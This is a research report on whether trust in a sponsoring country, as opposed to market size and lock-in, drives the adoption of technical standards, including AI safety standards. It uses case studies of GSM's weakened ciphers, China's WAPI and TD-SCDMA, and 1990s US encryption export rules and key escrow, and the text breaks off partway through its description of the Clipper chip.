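# Does a country's perceived trustworthiness change whether others adopt its AI safety standards?

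## How to tell trust from market size and lock-in

A technical standard is a written specification, rule or test method that others can follow. Many of the standards a country uses come from elsewhere: foreign engineers drafted them, a foreign government promoted them, or an international committee settled them by vote. Governments are now writing AI safety standards, including methods for testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities, and want other countries to use them. Whether other countries do so may depend on how far they trust the country that wrote the standard. It may also depend on other factors, such as how much they sell to that country and what equipment they already own.

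Rules on genetically modified crops show how hard it is to tell trust from market size. The United States and the European Union wrote different rules, and the political scientist Daniel Drezner observed in Cato Unbound (2007) that the rest of the world split between the two. A government that chose the European rules could have passed the same law, word for word, either because its officials believed that European regulators judged the risks more carefully or because its farmers wanted to keep selling to Europe.

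### Who writes standards and who adopts them

In *Standards for global markets*, Büthe and Mattli (2010) use "standard" only for voluntary specifications, and note that these become binding only when a law or regulation adopts them. A broader definition that includes compulsory standards suits the question of trust better, because the question arises for both kinds. A standard's sponsor is the country or body that wrote it and promotes it abroad.

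Büthe and Mattli describe four ways standards come about. A public agency with sole authority over a subject may write the standard itself. Several agencies may each write one and compete for users, in which case the agency that controls access to the most desirable market may win, since producers like to build to one specification worldwide. Firms may compete in the same way, alone or in small consortia, as they did over the Blu-ray disc. Or a broad range of interested parties may cooperate in a private organisation that everyone recognises as the proper forum.

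For manufactured goods, this last route matters most. Two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), produced about 80 per cent of international product standards by that 2010 estimate; Büthe and Mattli, in *The New Global Rulers*, put the share at 85 per cent. ISO's members are national bodies, one per country, and in most rich countries these are private too. Each national body has one vote in the final stages. Before that, a draft passes through working groups and committees, where most experts come from industry and their firms pay their costs.

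The committees aim at consensus, which ISO and IEC define as the absence of sustained opposition, meaning opposition for which a national body gives a technical reason. Committees have overruled objections that came without one. A delegate who distrusts a standard's sponsor therefore has an incentive to object to something technical, such as test tolerances, and the record may not show the distrust. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also obliges governments to base regulations that affect market access on international standards whenever possible. A country can therefore write a foreign-drafted standard into law without having formed any view of the drafters.

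Adoption takes five forms. A legislature can copy a foreign standard into law, a firm can comply with one to sell abroad, a national body can vote for one in a committee, and a manufacturer can build one into its products. A regulator can also accept the results of tests that a foreign laboratory ran under the standard, sometimes through a mutual recognition agreement, under which countries accept one another's results without repeating the tests. How much the adopter risks varies widely among these forms. A vote commits nobody to using the standard, and an exporter that follows a foreign labelling rule risks some money, while a regulator that accepts foreign test results gives up its own check of the product.

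### Three beliefs about a sponsor

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. The paper distinguishes this from trustworthiness, which consists of three qualities in the other party: ability in a particular domain, benevolence towards you, and integrity, meaning adherence to principles you find acceptable.

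Applied to countries, these become beliefs about a sponsor's competence, its intentions towards the adopter, and whether it keeps its word. Together they make up its perceived trustworthiness. These beliefs can conflict. A government may think a foreign agency is the best in the world at its subject and be wary of it for that reason, since only a very skilled author could plant a flaw that nobody else would find.

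The model is harder to apply to countries, because Mayer and colleagues built it for two identifiable parties inside an organisation. They complained that earlier research often failed to say who was trusting whom, and "country A trusts country B" has the same fault. What matters is whether the people making the decision trust the other country. For a vote on a standard, those people are the engineers on a national body's committee, and for a law they are ministers and officials. The public's trust matters only so far as the public can punish either group for its choice. These groups do not always agree, so an opinion poll about China or America is weak evidence about a committee vote. Tripathi (2025), in *Geopolitics of AI Standardisation and its Impact on Fundamental Rights*, draws on work by von Ingersleben-Seip to report that experts from rival powers will cooperate on AI in transnational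 standards organisations, while their governments are not ready to collaborate on ethical AI standards in international ones.

Some governments also trust more readily than others, regardless of which country they are dealing with. If a government rejects every country's standards, that reflects its general reluctance to trust more than the trustworthiness of any one country. Comparing how the same government responds to standards from two different countries is therefore more useful.

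### Network effects and lock-in

Standards would spread even if trust played no part, and some would become nearly impossible to replace. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the best-known example. Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter so that the typebars would clash less often, and Remington took over the manufacturing rights in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and some rival designs had no typebars to clash. The pioneers of touch typing then adapted it to Remington's layout. Typists learned the layout that offices owned, which gave offices more reason to buy machines with that layout. Retraining typists grew more expensive while rearranging the keys on a new machine grew cheaper, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without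 typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option. Hardly anyone later switched to a rival layout patented by August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey, even though US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that it would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

David attributed the outcome to three conditions: the parts of the system had to fit together, costs fell as use spread, and people could not easily undo their investment in learning.

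Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled the buyer's side. A telephone is worth more when more people have one, which is a direct network effect. A computer is worth more when others own the same kind, because programmers then write more software for it, and this effect is indirect. In the model a buyer's gain from product *i* is

*r* + *v*(*yᵢᵉ*) − *pᵢ*

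where *r* is the buyer's basic willingness to pay, *yᵢᵉ* is the number of users the buyer expects in the product's network, *v* is the value of having that many fellow users, and *pᵢ* is the price. The expectation does much of the work. When products cannot operate together, the same costs and tastes can support several different outcomes. If buyers expect one seller to dominate they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate.

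Reputation also matters in explanations based on market size. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with good reputations or large networks tend to resist compatibility with their rivals, and they noted in passing that buyers may treat market share as a sign of quality. But a reputation for winning differs from a reputation for honesty, because an adopter can expect a country's standard to win and still doubt that the country is honest.

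*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how early accidents can permanently decide which technology wins. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and each technology becomes more attractive with every user it gains. An adopter who prefers B gets *a* + *s*·*n*ₐ from A and *b* + *s*·*n*ᵦ from B, where *b* is larger than *a*, *s* is the value of each earlier user, and *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ are the numbers of earlier users of each technology. The exposition *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* shows that once A's lead exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*s*, even adopters who prefer B choose A, so every later adopter does too.

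If some people prefer B because they suspect A's sponsor, and that preference is worth 5 while each existing user adds 0.5, they will adopt A anyway once its lead passes 10. Their suspicion will then not show in the adoption figures. Early on, though, a little suspicion can have a large effect. With the same numbers on both sides, each technology starts with an even chance of taking the market, and a lead of only five adopters raises A's chance to about 73 per cent. Trust and lock-in can therefore both explain an outcome, since trust may determine which technology wins and lock-in may then keep it in place long after the trust has gone.

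*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the first version of the model, gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. By chance, more drivers start using one side, and the rest follow. Arthur warned against concluding afterwards that the winning side must have been better, and it would be just as wrong to conclude that drivers trusted it more.

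Researchers disagree about how often lock-in keeps people using something inferior. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, argued that QWERTY and foreign variants such as AZERTY were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. In a weightier example, Cowan (1990) argued that light-water reactors dominate the nuclear power market, despite being seen as inferior to other designs, largely because the US Navy developed them early for submarines. According to a critical encyclopaedia entry at FindLaw, this literature uses "lock-in" to mean an inferior outcome where superior alternatives exist. Here it means staying with a standard because equipment, skills and partners already depend on it and switching is difficult. That can happen with good standards as well as bad ones, so this section does not need to settle the dispute.

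### Market size, committee procedure and imitation

Market pull, the incentive to follow a sponsor's standard in order to sell in its market, is a more direct influence than trust. Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* traces the regulatory power of the United States and the European Union to the size of their internal markets. Effective global rules follow when the two agree, but if they disagree and switching would be very costly for both, rival standards result, as happened with genetically modified crops.

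Trust plays no part in Drezner's account, which draws on four fields
 (internet governance, financial codes, genetically modified crops and drug patents). Drezner conceded in Cato Unbound that drug patents were a possible exception, since campaigners appeared to win a public health exemption in 2001, although he argued that the two great powers later narrowed it. Four fields are limited evidence for such a general claim, but the mechanism is hard to doubt. Anu Bradford's work on the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad through firms and foreign legislatures, adds conditions beyond market size.

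Market size explains less well what happens inside ISO and the IEC. Mattli and Büthe (2003) argued in *Setting International Standards* that influence there depends on how well a country's own system for making standards fits the international one. The United States has several hundred competing standards organisations, which treat news from ISO and the IEC as something to sell to their members. A European country usually has one national organisation with a hierarchy much like ISO's, so its firms hear of proposals early and its delegates present a single position.

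Büthe and Mattli tested the idea on 1,385 survey responses from firms in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Among European respondents, 93 per cent agreed that standards should be developed "first and foremost" at the international level, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. American firms also reported more often that the first drafts of international standards differed from their existing practice. The American and European economies are about the same size, so market power alone should not produce such a gap. However, the evidence consists of firms' own reports and comes from industries such as steel, rubber and chemicals, where few people suspect that foreign standards conceal anything, so it cannot rule out that trust matters in fields where concealment is the main worry.

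Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the spread of liberal policies, distinguishes four mechanisms by which governments adopt one another's policies. Under coercion, a stronger party attaches rewards or penalties to the choice. Under competition, a government matches its rivals for fear of losing trade or investment. Under learning, it changes its mind based on evidence of how a policy worked elsewhere. Under emulation, it copies respected or similar countries without much evidence. In all four, one country's choice affects another's. The review *Transnational diffusion* reports a consensus that diffusion results from this interdependence, so two countries that separately reach the same rule because they had the same problem are not an example of diffusion.

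In a later volume, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons found strong support for competition and emulation, and concluded that learning in the textbook sense requires more information and inference than governments can manage. Emulation is hard to classify because it does not always reflect trust. A ministry that cannot evaluate a rule itself may copy a country it trusts to do so competently, or it may copy the rule because everyone else in its region has.

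### Putting the forces on one scale

A simple rule helps to show when trust can change a decision and when it cannot. It is an illustration made for this report, with invented numbers, and nobody has estimated it. An adopter takes up a foreign standard if

*M* + *N* + *Q* − *S* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L* > 0

*M* is the value of access to the sponsor's market, *N* the benefit of using what others use, *Q* the gain in quality over the alternative, and *S* the cost of switching. The last term concerns a hidden weakness, meaning a flaw or means of control, deliberate or not, that the sponsor may know of and the adopter cannot easily see. The adopter thinks there is a probability *p* that one exists and a probability *d* of detecting it in time, and would suffer a loss *L* if it failed to. Doubts about competence and about intentions both raise *p*. Verifiability, or how well an adopter can check a standard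 for itself, raises *d*. Doubts about reliability mostly affect *M* instead, by making market access look temporary.

Let *M* = 3, *N* = 4, *Q* = 1, *S* = 2 and *L* = 40. Everything except the hidden weakness then adds up to 6.

| Believed chance of a weakness (*p*) | Chance of detecting it (*d*) | Expected loss | Balance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | +5 | Adopt |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 8 | −2 | Refuse |
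| 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | +4.4 | Adopt |

Only trust differs between the first and second rows, and that difference reverses the decision. In the third row, the adopter is as suspicious as in the second but adopts because it can inspect better, which shows that better inspection can substitute for trust. With *d* at 0.9, even an adopter certain of a weakness would adopt, since the expected loss would be 4 and the gain would be 6.

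Other changes lead the adopter to accept even if it distrusts the sponsor. If *M* rises from 3 to 6, the suspicious adopter in the second row accepts, with a balance of +1. If *L* falls from 40 to 5, as for a standard on paper sizes, the deduction for suspicion falls from 8 to 1. If the adopter already uses the standard, the cost of switching counts in favour of keeping it, and the second row becomes 3 + 4 + 1 + 2 − 8 = +2. A country might therefore refuse a new standard from a sponsor it distrusts but keep using an old one from the same sponsor, without being inconsistent.

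Adopters' decisions also depend on what they expect others to do, as with Katz and Shapiro's buyers. A mildly suspicious government with *p* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.5 has an expected loss of 4 and a balance of +2, so it adopts. If it expects others to stay away, so that *N* drops from 4 to 1, its balance falls to −1 and it refuses, even though its own trust has not changed.

### Signs that separate the explanations

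Most adoptions fit several explanations at once. The informative ones are those where the explanations part company.

| Explanation | What adoption should follow | A sign that the others do not predict |
|---|---|---|
| Network effects and lock-in | The number of existing users and the cost of replacing equipment | Users keep the standard after its sponsor has lost both its reputation and its market share |
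| Market power | Sales to the sponsor's market | Firms comply on goods for export and ignore the standard at home |
| Institutional fit | Early and united participation in committees | A country does well in one forum and badly in another with different procedures |
| Policy diffusion | Pressure, rivals' choices, evidence of results, or the example of peers | Governments follow rivals or peers even when they sell little to the sponsor |
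| Perceived trustworthiness | Beliefs about the sponsor's competence, intentions and reliability | Adopters refuse from one sponsor what they accept from another, above all where a loss would be large and inspection is hard |

The best evidence for trust would be a change in what others adopted after a disclosure that altered their beliefs about a sponsor but not its market or the installed equipment. It would be nearly as good if a sponsor opened a design to outside examination and those who had refused it then accepted it. Market size could not explain that shift, because the market would be the same as before. If adopters learn something alarming and carry on, the evidence is harder to interpret, because they may have trusted the sponsor all along or may have had too much to lose by leaving.

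Other motives are most easily mistaken for trust when military allies adopt one another's standards. Mayer and colleagues list several conditions under which people cooperate without trust: someone else may be ready to punish bad behaviour, little may be at stake, or the other party's own motives may lead it to do what you want anyway. A lack of alternatives can have the same effect. Allies often meet more than one of these conditions. Two governments with a common adversary both want the weaknesses in their shared equipment fixed, so each can rely on the other's self-interest. A country that depends on the sponsor's army may also fear the consequences of refusing, which is coercion. Allied forces also need equipment that works together, which is a network effect.

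Predictability is not enough for trust either. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Subordinates can predict the punishment, so they avoid bringing bad news. Although alliances matter a great deal in the choice of 5G suppliers, a correlation between alliance and adoption could therefore reflect trust, fear or common interest. Separating these explanations requires looking for allies that refuse each other's standards while the alliance holds, and for countries outside the alliance that accept a standard after examining it themselves.

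## Mobile and wireless standards from Europe and China

GSM, the European standard for digital mobile phones, spread to almost every country with encryption that its designers had deliberately weakened. WAPI, a Chinese standard for securing wireless networks, relied on a cipher that outsiders could not inspect, and it received only eight votes at ISO in 2006. Adopters seem to have tolerated doubtful security in the European standard but not in the Chinese one. Distrust of China could explain the difference, but so could the fact that WAPI, unlike GSM, had to displace a rival already in some 200 million devices.

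### How GSM spread

Western Europe had five analogue mobile systems before GSM, and a phone that worked in one country was often useless in the next. In 1982 Nordic and Dutch operators proposed a common digital system, and operators from 13 countries spent the next five years settling its basic design. They expected two large benefits, economies of scale and international roaming (Dupuis 2007, *From Concept To Reality*). Manufacturers could spread their costs over a whole continent, and subscribers could use one phone across it.

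On 7 September 1987, fifteen operators signed a memorandum of understanding in Copenhagen. According to Ericsson's *All agreed*, it covered timetables for buying and commissioning equipment, numbering plans and principles for setting tariffs. The signatories also agreed to start service in 1991 (Zhou, 2007, *Technical base, interests, and power in the two-level game*). Manufacturers could therefore plan their investments around a known set of customers. In Katz and Shapiro's terms, the operators led people to expect a large network before anyone owned a GSM phone.

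European governments then made it hard for operators to choose anything but GSM. The European Commission had proposed reserving a 900 MHz radio band in 1986, according to GSMA's *Our history*. Temple's *GSM MoU The Commercial Strategy* (2007) describes how a directive set the band aside for GSM and how governments licensed pairs of competing operators with GSM explicitly in mind. The United States, by contrast, let its operators choose their digital system.

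Nobody outside Europe had to adopt GSM, and equipment makers sold it market by market. Tech Insider's *GSM Milestones* lists 13 networks in 7 areas at the end of 1992 and 32 in 18 areas a year later. By the early 2000s, roughly two-thirds of the world's digital phones used GSM. Somewhat more than a tenth used the American CDMA system, and well under a tenth used PDC, which stayed in Japan. On the twentieth anniversary of the Copenhagen agreement, Mobile News reported that GSM had more than 2.5 billion users and 700 operators in 218 countries and territories, and accounted for about three-quarters of all mobile subscriptions.

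Scale explains most of this without reference to trust. Bach (2000) argues in *International Cooperation and the Logic of Networks* that the single European standard gave manufacturers a home market large enough to make them world leaders. Buyers in Africa and Asia then got cheaper equipment and more roaming partners from GSM, whatever they thought of European governments. Japan was rich and technically admired, and few countries suspected it of spying through telephones, but its PDC standard still did not spread abroad.

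### What buyers knew about GSM's encryption

A GSM phone encrypts a call by mixing it with a stream of bits generated from a secret key, and the base station uses the same key to decrypt it. An eavesdropper has to guess the key or find a flaw in the cipher. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys.

Some of GSM's engineers wanted a 128-bit key. Four of them told the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten that negotiators from Britain, and possibly elsewhere, opposed this. In The Local's *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* (2014), Thomas Haug, one of GSM's main architects, recalled a British delegate telling him that the secret services "wanted to weaken the security so they could eavesdrop more easily". Jan Arild Audestad of the Norwegian operator Telenor remembered a request for a 48-bit key.

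West Germany objected because it wanted protection against East German spying, according to Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from the UK*. The resulting cipher, A5/1, had 54 effective bits, according to Færaas (2014) in *We Were Pressured to Weaken the Mobile Security in the 80's*. That gave 64 times as many keys as the British request, but 128 bits would have given about 2 × 10²² times as many again. The engineers were describing events from a quarter of a century earlier, so the details may be off. West Germany, a close ally of Britain, opposed the weakness because a third country could exploit it, which does not require any suspicion of Britain's intentions towards West Germany.

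A second cipher, A5/2, was weaker still. *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm* (laforge, 2010) reconstructs its history from meeting reports. Its designers worked in secret in the late 1980s and deliberately made it weaker than A5/1, so that manufacturers could sell equipment to the eastern bloc without supplying the better cipher. But a 2004 paper submitted to 3GPP, which maintains the GSM specifications, found that most GSM operators in the world were using A5/2 because of export controls.

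These operators at least knew that a second cipher existed. The European standards institute ETSI had published its *Report on the specification and evaluation of the GSM cipher algorithm A5/2* (1996), although the design remained secret. An operator that received A5/2 because of export controls could infer that the sellers were keeping a stronger cipher for themselves. It could not easily work out how much weaker A5/2 was, and its subscribers had even less information.

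The designers of GEA-1, a 1990s cipher for mobile data, hid its weakness. ETSI announced the cipher in its *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage* (1998) but did not publish its design. More than twenty years later, an anonymous source gave the algorithm to European researchers. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) showed that the cipher provided only about 40 bits of security, despite its 64-bit key.

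GEA-1 loads its key into three shift registers, which are rows of bits that the cipher shifts and recombines at each step. Two of the registers together hold 64 bits and should be able to start in almost any of 2⁶⁴ states, but the loading procedure allows only 2⁴⁰, about 17 million times fewer. An attacker with 65 bits of known output and 44.5 GiB of memory can therefore recover the starting state in about 2⁴⁰ trials. Beierle and colleagues judged such a reduction highly unlikely to happen by chance and concluded that the designers had deliberately limited the cipher to 40 bits. Knight reports in *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design* that the organisation that designed the cipher then admitted weakening it on purpose. Its successor, GEA-2, did not have the same flaw, but the researchers found a slower attack on it. Ruhr University Bochum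 (2021) reported that the researchers also asked ETSI to remove GEA-2 from phones, and that ETSI agreed.

No country appears to have refused GSM because of its encryption, even though buyers of A5/2 had reason to be suspicious and buyers of GEA-1 would have had reason if they had known. The alternatives were poor. The analogue networks that GSM replaced had no encryption, and anyone with a cheap radio scanner could listen to them, as the operators' association GSMA later pointed out in defence of A5/1. American export rules restricted strong encryption, so a buyer gained little by choosing an American system instead. A government could also limit the risk by keeping its secrets off ordinary mobile phones.

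Disclosure did not drive buyers away either. After researchers published a practical attack on A5/2 in 2003, the paper before 3GPP warned of eavesdropping and fraud. Operators kept GSM and replaced the cipher, which took about four years according to Osmocom's *Withdrawal of A5/2 algorithim support*. This is consistent with lock-in, since replacing a cipher costs far less than replacing a national network. Operators may also have retained some trust in the standards bodies to repair the damage, and we cannot separate the two explanations using the adoption record. A5/1 has lasted even longer. *A5/1 is in the Air* (Koch, Nettersheim and colleagues, 2025) investigates its use in live networks, partly because attackers may be able to push newer phones back onto GSM.

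### China's mandate for WAPI

By 2001 cryptographers had found serious flaws in WEP, the original encryption for Wi-Fi. It used a weak 40-bit key that every user of a network had to share. The Chinese government set up a working group to write something better, and the group produced WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure). China had a reasonable technical complaint about the foreign standard, as well as an interest in building up its own industry.

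In November 2003 two Chinese agencies banned the production, import and sale of wireless network equipment that did not comply with WAPI. They later gave foreign firms until June 2004 to comply. China classed WAPI's algorithm as a national secret and licensed it only to selected Chinese companies, eleven according to *WAPI* (Gao, 2008). To sell in China, a foreign manufacturer had to reach a production agreement with one of these companies, many of which were its competitors.

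Foreign firms feared for their trade secrets. The chip maker Broadcom warned that it might give up the Chinese market, and Intel announced in April 2004 that it had no plans to support WAPI. IEEE 802, which writes the Wi-Fi specifications for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional body, had already written to the Chinese government with its concerns. In March, the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative wrote jointly to two Chinese vice-premiers, calling the mandate a dangerous precedent for using standards as trade barriers.

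China suspended the mandate indefinitely on 21 April 2004. Gao reports that in return, the United States promised to ease some restrictions on high-technology exports and to support China's bid for market economy status at the World Trade Organization. Both governments bargained over the standard, and the joint letter had presented the mandate as a trade problem, so the dispute is weak evidence that American officials distrusted the cipher.

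WAPI's trouble inside China is better evidence about the effect of Wi-Fi's installed base. Zhou interviewed people in the Chinese industry and found that the large equipment makers Huawei and ZTE did not invest seriously in WAPI because Wi-Fi was mature and customers liked it. The network operators already had wireless services based on Wi-Fi. The laptop maker Founder got a WAPI product certified, but officials told Gao that its access points were too expensive to produce and did not work with existing Wi-Fi equipment. Suspicion that China had planted a weakness in WAPI to use against foreigners would have given these Chinese firms little reason to avoid it, yet they stayed with Wi-Fi.

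The government was more willing to adopt WAPI for its own use. In December 2005 three ministries told public bodies to give priority to domestic wireless technology. A Huawei executive linked this policy to the state's earlier preference for Chinese versions of Linux, which came from fear of backdoors in Microsoft products. In this case China was the adopter that distrusted foreign technology, and it acted on that distrust in government offices, where a leak would do the most harm and where it did not need companies and consumers to agree.

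### The ISO ballot of 2006

China had applied in July 2004 to make WAPI an international standard. IEEE had written the rival standard, 802.11i, to fix Wi-Fi's security, and it used AES, a published cipher. Carlo (2004), presenting IEEE's work at a conference, listed the United Kingdom as the country submitting 802.11i to ISO, so the contest was not purely between the United States and China.

The United States refused visas to three of the five Chinese experts who were due to attend a meeting in Orlando in November 2004. At the next meeting, in Frankfurt, the organisers took WAPI off the agenda on procedural grounds, and the Chinese delegation walked out. ISO later agreed to consider both proposals, and national bodies voted on them between October 2005 and March 2006.

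| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 802.11i | 24 | 3 |
| WAPI | 8 | 17 |

IT World Canada took these totals from a statement by ISO. National bodies voted on each proposal separately, so they could support both or neither. Gao counts 31 ballots on 802.11i and 30 on WAPI, which implies a few abstentions on each.

IEEE had tried hard to win those votes. In January its 802.11 Working Group drew up *Proposed general comments for NB's on ISO/IEC JTC1 Fast Track ballot* (2006), a list of seven ready-made objections that a national body could attach to a vote against WAPI. Two were about scope, on the ground that other committees dealt with digital certificates and authentication. Another was that WAPI was too immature for ISO's fast-track procedure, since it had changed substantially as late as August 2005.

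Three objections concerned the installed base of Wi-Fi devices. WAPI would remove the old WEP option, making more than 200 million existing devices noncompliant with the standard. New 802.11i devices were going into use at 275,000 a day, while non-Chinese companies had tried for two years without success to buy any WAPI device. If ISO approved only WAPI, its standard would diverge from all future versions of Wi-Fi.

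Only one of the seven concerned the secret cipher, SMS4. IEEE argued that nobody could evaluate a standard built on an undisclosed algorithm, and proposed that China either publish SMS4 and allow time for outside review or make another algorithm mandatory. The argument would apply equally to a secret cipher from any country. According to Gao, some voters also worried that they could not rule out backdoor access to encrypted material.

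Chinese officials gave a very different account. The working group behind WAPI called the result unjust and accused IEEE of "dirty tricks including deception, misinformation, confusion and reckless charging", in a statement that Updegrove (2006) reproduced in *ISO Says “No” to WAPI, China is Not Amused*. The group claimed to have 49 pieces of evidence that IEEE had misled voters, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*, and it blamed Intel's dominance of the process. China's national body had already argued in a December 2005 letter to other national bodies that WAPI was mature, that its late changes were minor, and that keeping WEP would compromise security. China appealed twice, and its delegation walked out of the June meeting in Prague that was to discuss the result.

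Parts of this complaint are justified. The visa refusals kept Chinese experts from explaining their proposal, and some voters who had no stake in WAPI also remarked on the intense lobbying, InformationWeek reported. China's point about WEP was also fair, since 802.11i kept that broken security method to support old equipment. But IEEE's lobbying consisted largely of arguments that voters could check, and the late changes and missing products were real. IEEE accused the Chinese side of refusing anything short of full approval, according to Tech Monitor.

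### Why WAPI lost

The installed base of existing equipment is enough to explain WAPI's commercial failure, since it failed even among Chinese firms. The ballot is harder to explain this way, because a vote does not oblige anyone to use a standard, so delegates have less reason than manufacturers to worry about the cost of replacing equipment.

IEEE also had a great procedural advantage. ISO had been adopting its network standards for about twenty years, usually without controversy, and a member of the working group told IT World Canada that nobody had brought in an amendment from outside before. This fits Mattli and Büthe's argument that influence depends on how well a sponsor fits the institution. IEEE's advantage could also count as trust, and Fierce Network's *802.11i gets favorable vote from ISO* attributed the outcome partly to most members' trust in IEEE. If so, members trusted an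 engineering body with a long record and contributors from about 30 countries, which is little evidence of what they thought of the American government.

Secrecy mattered to voters. In their ballot comments, some cited the closed process and the undisclosed algorithms, while others cited incompatibility with existing Wi-Fi. Some may also have distrusted China without writing it down, but even a delegate with no view of China could object to the secrecy.

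Later events help to separate the effect of secrecy from other possible reasons for WAPI's rejection. China published WAPI's cipher, SMS4, in January 2006, too late for a proper review before the ballot closed. China National Body's *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008) proposed WAPI again, this time as a stand-alone standard, and China submitted a further proposal in 2009. WAPI still did not become an international standard, but the cipher on its own, renamed SM4, entered ISO's standard list of block ciphers in 2021. That list can hold many ciphers, so admitting a Chinese one did not require anyone to give up Wi-Fi.

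Publishing the Chinese cipher SM4 was not enough to win ISO's approval for WAPI, but it did make the cipher acceptable where it had no entrenched rival. If distrust of China had been decisive on its own, ISO should have rejected SM4 too, although the two decisions were fifteen years apart and opinions of the cipher may have changed for other reasons. GSM's secret ciphers had escaped the same scrutiny largely because they arrived earlier, when buyers had nothing better to compare them with, whereas by 2006 voters could choose a standard with a cipher that anyone could examine.

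### TD-SCDMA and the limits of openness

China's standard for third-generation mobile phones, TD-SCDMA, helps test the role of secrecy because its sponsors developed it much more openly than WAPI. The Chinese firm Datang led the work, and foreign manufacturers took part through joint ventures and trials. The International Telecommunication Union accepted it as one of the world's third-generation standards. Zhou contrasts this openness with WAPI's closed development, which kept foreign firms from assessing the technology.

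The state gave TD-SCDMA money, spectrum and the status of a national standard, and China Mobile, the country's largest operator, eventually built its network on it. Some expected the size of the Chinese market to be enough to spread the standard abroad. In *China may back local 3G tech first* (2005), a manager at LG Electronics India predicted that success at home would make TD-SCDMA cheap enough to export. Analysts at ABI Research were more doubtful, and RCR Wireless News' *TD-SCDMA protocol to face challenges beyond China* (2008) reported that they expected it to run into trouble abroad.

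The standard did not sell itself even in China. Figures that Knowledge at Wharton gave about two years after the three national operators had launched their services allow a comparison with the European WCDMA and American CDMA2000 systems:

| Operator | 3G standard | All subscribers (millions) | 3G subscribers (millions) | Share on 3G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | TD-SCDMA | 600 | 27 | 4.5% |
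| China Unicom | WCDMA | 174.5 | 18.5 | 10.6% |
| China Telecom | CDMA2000 | 100 | 16.4 | 16.4% |

China Mobile had the most third-generation customers, but it had persuaded a much smaller share of its subscribers to move to third-generation service than its rivals had. Zhou found that before the launch the operators preferred the foreign systems, which suited their existing networks, and that their executives had enough political standing to resist the ministry promoting TD-SCDMA.

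Foreign operators had even less reason to choose TD-SCDMA. The rival systems had a head start in equipment and roaming partners, and Qualcomm claimed royalties on TD-SCDMA too, which reduced any saving on patents. The European Union urged China not to deploy it, citing higher costs and incompatible roaming. European manufacturers also had their own standard to sell. None of these objections concerned spying. TD-SCDMA was used almost entirely in China, much as PDC had been confined to Japan.

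A large home market could thus sustain a standard without leading other countries to adopt it. IT World Canada calculated that a tenth of China's mobile users would be 60 million people, enough for reasonable success without any foreign customers. GSM had needed several countries from the start, and its sponsors had designed it for roaming between them. China and its rivals share a 5G specification, so a country that distrusts China no longer has a separate Chinese standard to reject and must instead decide whether to use Chinese suppliers.

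## American encryption export rules and key escrow in the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States restricted the encryption that its companies could sell abroad. Similar export controls had left many GSM operators outside Europe with the weaker A5/2 cipher. From 1993 the United States also promoted key escrow, in which a third party keeps copies of the keys to encrypted messages so that police with a court order can read them. Many of its allies rejected escrow, but in 1998 they agreed to common limits on encryption exports. The United States sponsored both proposals, so its reputation alone cannot explain why these allies accepted one and refused the other.

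### What the export rules allowed

American law classed encryption as a munition, alongside rocket launchers. Companies could sell encryption products of any strength at home but needed a State Department licence to export them. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that even someone offering free encryption software for download needed one. Exported products were usually limited to 40-bit keys. This limit also weakened products sold at home, since most companies did not want to pay for two versions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains.

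A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. Trying every 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in five seconds would need nearly four days for 56-bit keys and about two years and eight months for 64-bit keys.

*A Milestone in Encryption Control*, by Jarvis and Martin, describes a deal that Vice President Al Gore offered companies in October 1996. For two years they could export 56-bit encryption after a single government review if they committed to building "key recovery" into future products. Key recovery was the new name for escrow, in a version that let private firms hold the keys. Licences lasted six months, and companies that made no progress could lose them. President Clinton then moved civilian encryption from the munitions rules to the Commerce Department.

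The government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products in 1998. In January 2000 it opened most of the world market to 128-bit encryption. According to madicon's customer notice *US export regulation changes* (2000), companies could even sell retail products to foreign governments after a one-time review.

### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992, AT&T announced a telephone scrambler that would have made calls effectively impossible to tap. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it. The government announced the chip in April 1993, offering manufacturers strong encryption that they could export freely, on condition that American agents could obtain the keys.

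Each chip had its own serial number and "unit key". The government split a copy of the unit key into two shares and gave one to each of two escrow agencies. Neither agency could work out the key from its own share. One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, and the other was part of the Treasury Department.

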